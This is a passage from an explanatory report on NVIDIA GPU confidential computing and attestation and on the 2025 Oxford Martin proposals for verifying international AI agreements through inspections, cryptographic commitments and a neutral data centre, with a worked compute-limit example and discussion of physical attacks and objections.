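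NVIDIA's release notes for one Blackwell model, the RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition, describe a mode in which each confidential virtual machine gets one GPU and the two exchange encrypted data through a bounce buffer. The GPU also encrypts what it sends to its external memory chips. The mode therefore protects data in the server's memory, on the link and in the device's memory, as in Atamli's application. The resemblance is weak evidence of a connection, because any engineer who wanted to protect the whole route would have to cover the same three places. The mode did not yet support key rotation, the regular replacement of keys to limit how much data a stolen key can expose.

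Larger models need several GPUs. NVIDIA's *GPU and Switch Attestation* describes a confidential virtual machine with multiple GPUs connected by NVSwitch, the company's switch for traffic between them. The customer can attest the switches as well as the GPUs.

NVIDIA also provides attestation for network devices, the part of its business that came from Mellanox. It first released its guide, *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, in August 2023, added material on the BlueField-3 DPU and the ConnectX-8 network card in early 2025, and was still revising it in March 2026. Reference measurements are the values a verifier should find if a device is running the expected firmware.

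A customer can check a GPU with NVIDIA's Attestation Suite, which includes remote services that check reports, supply reference measurements and show whether NVIDIA has withdrawn a device's certificate. The company describes attestation as "independent confirmation" that a system is authentic. This confirmation is independent of the cloud operator but not of NVIDIA, which makes the chip, publishes the reference measurements and runs the services. A customer can run the verifier locally but still needs NVIDIA's certificates and reference measurements.

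Intel (2026) offers a way to check a confidential virtual machine and its NVIDIA GPUs in one procedure. Customers need both checks because the software that collects the GPU's report runs inside the virtual machine. If an attacker controls the virtual machine, a good GPU report does not make the data safe.

### What outsiders could check

The main independent study of this system is *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), by researchers at IBM and Ohio State University, who presented a later version at the MLSys conference in 2026. They tried to reconstruct how the protection works because NVIDIA has published only high-level overviews. They could experiment with some components but had to infer the design of others.

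They stress that the GPU cannot provide confidential computing by itself. It depends on a confidential virtual machine, which in turn needs a processor feature such as Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV. On the GPU, the work is spread across several pieces of hardware:

- A "foundation security processor" acts as the root of trust and starts the chain of checks on the GPU's firmware.
- A system processor manages the GPU and negotiates encryption keys.
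- A dedicated security engine switches on the confidential mode, handles attestation, clears memory and protects commands and data.
- Copy engines move encrypted data between the server and the GPU.

The researchers counted 44 keys protecting the data paths across the PCIe connection. They also found that the confidential mode hides 99.78% of the GPU's control registers, which outside software can normally use to operate it. NVIDIA appears to have made a serious effort to shut out the host, but a mistake in any one of these engines or in the handling of a key could undermine the rest. The researchers reported all their security findings to NVIDIA's product security team.

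CENSUS, a security company, ran a narrower test on Google's cloud, using Intel TDX and NVIDIA's H100 (Hopper) GPU. CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of CC* reports that attestation worked for both the processor and the GPU, but the evaluators could not independently check the firmware that the results depended on. A valid report can show that a GPU is running firmware NVIDIA approved, but customers still have to trust NVIDIA about what that firmware does. A public log of software releases would help a little. The Trusted Computing Group points out that such a log stops an operator from secretly using a malicious version but doesn't guarantee that anyone has inspected the software.

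## The 2025 Oxford Martin report on verifying AI agreements

Customers of confidential computing have to trust the chip maker, which rival governments may refuse to do. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) looked for ways to check compliance with AI agreements that would work even without that trust.

Ahmad Atamli is 26th of the 27 authors, who are listed in roughly descending order of contribution. According to the author note, each contributed ideas or writing but does not necessarily agree with every claim. The note doesn't list individual contributions, so the arguments below are the group's.

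Atamli doesn't appear to have made any other public statement on AI governance, although a talk or interview could easily have been missed. His Oxford ties, as well as his expertise, may explain how he joined the project, since about a dozen of his co-authors had an Oxford affiliation.

### Why states struggle to check one another's computations

Harack and colleagues built their proposals around the specialised chips that developers need to build an AI model. Chips are physical, can be counted and come from a few suppliers, whereas the data and algorithms that developers also need are easy to copy and hide.

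Satellites can spot a large data centre and electricity records can show how much power it uses, but even detailed power readings don't reliably show what kind of work its chips are doing. It is also much easier for a state to prove that it ran a computation than to prove that it didn't. To prove that it didn't, it has to account for every machine that could have done the work, and the more it reveals, the more it exposes its commercial and military secrets.

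Harack and colleagues made four deliberately pessimistic assumptions, so that their proposals would also hold up in easier conditions:

- Developers will be able to train large models across several distant data centres with little loss of efficiency, so an agreement would have to cover small sites as well as large ones.
- Algorithms may improve quickly, so the same chips could produce much more capable models.
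- Militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work.
- Future treaties may have to cover even that secret work in detail.

All four concern how much the checks would have to cover, but the more serious problem may be whether a chip can withstand attacks by a state that owns it.

### What ordinary confidential computing leaves open

Confidential computing normally protects a customer from whoever runs the machine. Under an AI agreement, the Prover (the state trying to show that it complies) owns both the secrets and the machines, and the Verifier (the state checking this) needs evidence that the Prover can't fake. O’Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that chip designers have mostly tried to protect users, but here the users may be the attackers.

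The Verifier has to trust the chip maker, because it can't easily check the chip for a hidden flaw. An advanced chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, and the known ways of mapping them all would destroy the chip. Even after mapping one chip, no one could prove that the next was identical. Inspectors could watch the chips being made, but companies such as NVIDIA and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC would fear for their trade secrets.

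The Prover also has the machines in its own buildings, so it could attack them physically. Harack and colleagues note that NVIDIA did not intend confidential computing on its Hopper chips to resist sophisticated physical attacks. Even a genuine attestation report covers only the machine that produced it, so the Prover could run the banned computation on another machine.

### Mutual verification of hardware and code

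To close these gaps, Harack and colleagues propose that both states check the whole system, from the building to the software:

1. Inspectors compare the building, machines and cabling with an agreed design. They also look for hidden transmitters, which are now small enough to be hard to find.
2. The two sides make the hardware tamper-evident and monitor the entrances, staff and equipment with cameras and other sensors. Inspectors return for repairs, for random checks and when the Verifier raises a concern.
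3. Both sides review the code. Remote attestation then confirms that the machines are running the version they reviewed. Either side can keep some code or data hidden and let the other run agreed tests on it.
4. They set up a "digital perimeter", which stops data from entering or leaving unnoticed. This could be a complete disconnection from outside networks, or devices that record or encrypt all traffic.

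Power readings taken 1,000 times a second can reveal data from a GPU even when it uses confidential computing, so the sensors would have to report coarser totals. The Prover might also get information past the perimeter by hiding it in the last digits of ordinary outputs, where it would look like noise.

Inspections still can't show what is inside an advanced AI chip. Harack and colleagues therefore suggest leaving such chips outside the trusted part of the system and surrounding them with simpler devices. Inspectors can fully image some older, simpler kinds of chip, or the two states could manufacture the devices together. Atamli put as little code as possible in each enclave for the same reason, to limit what has to be trusted. The similarity doesn't show that he wrote this part of the report, since keeping the trusted computing base small is a standard principle. The group says it was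 inspired in part by FlexHEG, an earlier proposal to place a secure processor next to the AI chip.

### Two designs for verifiable confidential computing

With verifiable confidential computing, nobody else could tell what the Prover computed, but the Prover could later prove exactly and completely what it did. No existing system achieves this. Harack and colleagues describe two designs that might come close, both of which use cryptographic commitments. The Prover hashes some data x and gives the Verifier the short result:

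c = H(x)

Later, the Prover reveals x inside a secure facility, which hashes it again and checks that the result is still c. If the Prover has changed any part of x, the hashes won't match. A practical scheme would add a secret random value to prevent the Verifier from testing guesses about x. Such guessing seems possible with the hashes in Atamli's SQLite design.

In the confidential-computing design, the AI chips attest to their hardware and code and produce the commitments to their input and output data. Recent NVIDIA chips already have the necessary features, so states could start using this design fairly soon, though only with those chips.

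In the network design, devices on the connections between groups of chips produce the commitments. They save a full copy of the traffic for the Prover and send only the commitments to the Verifier. This also works with older chips and doesn't require the Verifier to trust the company that made them. But chips that work closely together exchange too much data to log, so the devices would have to be placed at the edge of a "pod" of dozens to hundreds of chips and could not monitor what happened inside it.

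Nobody has yet shown that network devices can be fast enough and simple enough for two rival states to trust. If the states can't agree on a device, each could supply its own and they could compare the commitments, with only the Prover's device keeping the data. Harack and colleagues think engineers could design and install devices outside the AI chip in as little as several months. Adding new features to the chips themselves would take years, because manufacturers would have to produce enough new chips to replace the old ones.

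### The neutral data centre

The two states still need somewhere to check the data against the commitments. The Prover would give away its secrets by sending its data to the Verifier, and it could learn how to pass the Verifier's tests if it received them.

Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre, run by a third country or an international institution, that both states inspect and monitor. Nothing goes in or out unless both agree. The Prover supplies its data, the Verifier supplies its tests, and confidential computing hides the data from the Verifier and the tests from the Prover. The centre reports the results to both states and then deletes the data. Each state might also keep the right to wipe or destroy the machines' memory if it feared an attack.

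The network design therefore removes the need for confidential computing in the Prover's data centre, but the neutral centre still depends on it.

For questions that may need human judgement, Harack and colleagues suggest that assessors could examine the data inside the centre and send out a single yes or no. An assessor's memory can't be wiped like a computer's, so the states might bar assessors from working for governments or leading AI companies for some years afterwards. In the most extreme version, assessors would live and work in isolation for years, which Harack's group considers unworkable in most cases.

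### Example: proving that a training run stayed within a limit

Suppose two countries agree that no training run may use more than 10²⁶ operations, and the Prover has trained a model with 8 × 10²⁵. These numbers are only for illustration. Using the tools that Harack and colleagues describe, it could prove this as follows:

1. Before training, the Prover writes a plan that sets out the data, algorithms, settings and starting values of the model, and commits to it.
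2. It shows that the starting values came from an agreed source of randomness. Otherwise it could start with a model it had already trained in secret and leave the earlier work out of the count.
3. During training, the chips or network devices commit to the data, the code and successive versions of the model. The Prover keeps the full record, called a training transcript.
4. The Prover sends the encrypted transcript to the neutral data centre, which checks it against the commitments.
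5. The centre reruns parts of the training to check that the recorded steps really produce the recorded model. It then counts the operations and tells both countries whether the run stayed within the limit.

The centre reruns only parts of the training because repeating all of it would take as much computation as the original. The results may differ slightly from the original ones because AI hardware introduces some noise. The Verifier has to decide how much difference to accept, and the Prover may try to hide something within that margin.

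The Verifier must also rule out work that the Prover left out of the transcript. Suppose the data centre has 20,000 chips, each capable of at most 10¹⁵ operations per second, and the run lasted 100 days, or 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds. The most the chips could have done is:

20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.73 × 10²⁶ operations

Subtracting the declared run leaves about 9.3 × 10²⁵ operations. These are under the limit on their own, but if the Prover secretly used them to train the same model further, the total would be far over it. The Verifier therefore has to account for the chips' other work and for any other data centre that could have contributed.

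If the Verifier checks only after training, the Prover could finish a banned model before anyone notices. Harack and colleagues suggest locking the chips until the neutral centre has approved the plan. Alternatively, the hardware could encrypt the finished model with a key from each country, so that the Prover can't use it until the Verifier releases its key.

Militaries may refuse to reveal where their chips are. For them, the group has a more speculative idea. Both sides would inspect a small data centre in a shipping container, and the Prover would then hide it while the Verifier stays in digital contact. A determined Verifier might still find the container by setting off an electromagnetic pulse or a minor earthquake and timing the response of its sensors.

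Even an accurate count of compute doesn't show that a model is safe. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses limits on training compute as a proxy, on the grounds that researchers don't yet understand AI safety well enough for more direct rules. If algorithms improve as quickly as Harack and colleagues assume, states would have to keep revising the limit.

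### What states could verify now and in five years

Harack and colleagues rated examples of five families of agreement:

| Agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Share AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Pool resources towards an international goal | Yes | Yes |
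| Detect and respond to computational emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computations in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The "political limits" mean that the state sharing its knowledge or chips must be willing to accept the risk of misuse. Weapons score poorly because almost any detail of their design could help an enemy, and because the Verifier would need to know that the weapon contains the approved model. Emergency powers are difficult because a mechanism that can shut down a dangerous AI system could also shut down a rival's industry.

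The biggest change is for data centres. Harack and colleagues estimate that a crash programme could cover a few important sites in about a year, and a more robust system covering more chips would take one to three years of intense work. But the "yes" in the table is stronger than their conclusion that it is "not yet fully clear" that a suitable neutral data centre can be built. They also believe that no civilian AI data centre can currently withstand a serious attack by a state with strong cyber capabilities. Both designs need the neutral centre, so the rating depends on building something that may prove impossible.

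### Physical attacks and other objections

Harack and colleagues warned that a state with physical access to the hardware might steal data or change how the system behaves. In autumn 2025, a few months after the report was published, academic researchers showed that such attacks were practical. They placed inexpensive equipment between a server's processor and its memory and extracted secrets from TEEs, including keys that sign attestation reports.

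A Prover with such a key could produce a valid report for a program that never ran. A cloud company that attacked its customers this way would risk its business, but a state could do it in its own building, with plenty of time and much more to gain.

The group's main defence is to monitor the hardware as well as attest it. It suggests inspections, cameras and "liveness pings", which are cryptographic challenges that each device would have to answer every few seconds. If the Prover disconnected a machine to tamper with it, the answers would stop. Other sensors would have their own keys, so the Prover would have to defeat several systems at once.

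This is a reasonable defence against tampering that starts after monitoring begins. It doesn't help if the Prover has already copied the keys, because the Prover can use the copies to answer the pings. Harack and colleagues suggest monitoring the supply chain and installing chips in front of inspectors, but that comes too late for chips a country already owns. The confidential-computing design is attractive because it can use existing chips, but the Verifier has the least reason to trust those chips. The network design is less exposed to this problem, and at the neutral centre both countries could watch new machines from the day they arrived.

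Other problems would remain even if the keys were safe. O'Gara and colleagues, drawing on an August 2024 workshop, ask what hardware changes TEEs would need to verify training across many machines and GPUs. Each GPU may see only part of the training data, so the whole dataset is hard to verify. An operator could also disguise a training run with irrelevant computation, or use a few compromised devices to connect clusters that are supposed to be separate. The mutual inspections would make hidden connections harder to set up, but the Verifier would have to check every site thoroughly.

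O'Gara and colleagues recommend several layers of defence, fewer components to protect, and mathematical proofs for the most critical software. Atamli also recommended such proofs in his thesis.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, studied projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. They drew on existing research and 18 expert interviews to describe six largely independent ways to check compliance: security features in chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. They found a plausible answer to every implementation problem they identified, but concluded that states could probably get round the chip features, taps and sensors until engineers made substantial progress.

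That broadly supports the Oxford Martin group's view that the hardware is promising but unfinished. But the two studies are not fully independent. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, co-wrote both, and Harack and colleagues thank Baker for his insights.

They differ more on how far verification can rely on people. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but are unsure how well these would work. Harack and colleagues assume that such programmes can help in open research but not in militaries or secret government projects, where a state could choose loyal staff or threaten their families. Since the hardware isn't ready, states that wanted an agreement soon might have to rely on people anyway and accept less certainty.

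Later work has not removed the technical doubts. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026), a survey of 20 mechanisms, lists several of those most needed for treaties, including on-chip meters and proof of training, as still in the research stage. It also lists using TEEs to attest AI workloads as needing more research, although the chips for it are already on sale. *How to Catch a GPU* (July 2026) covers technical feasibility but leaves out legal, commercial and sovereignty objections. Those objections could matter as much as the engineering, because both states would have to agree on where to put the neutral data centre and let a rival's inspectors into their own data centres.
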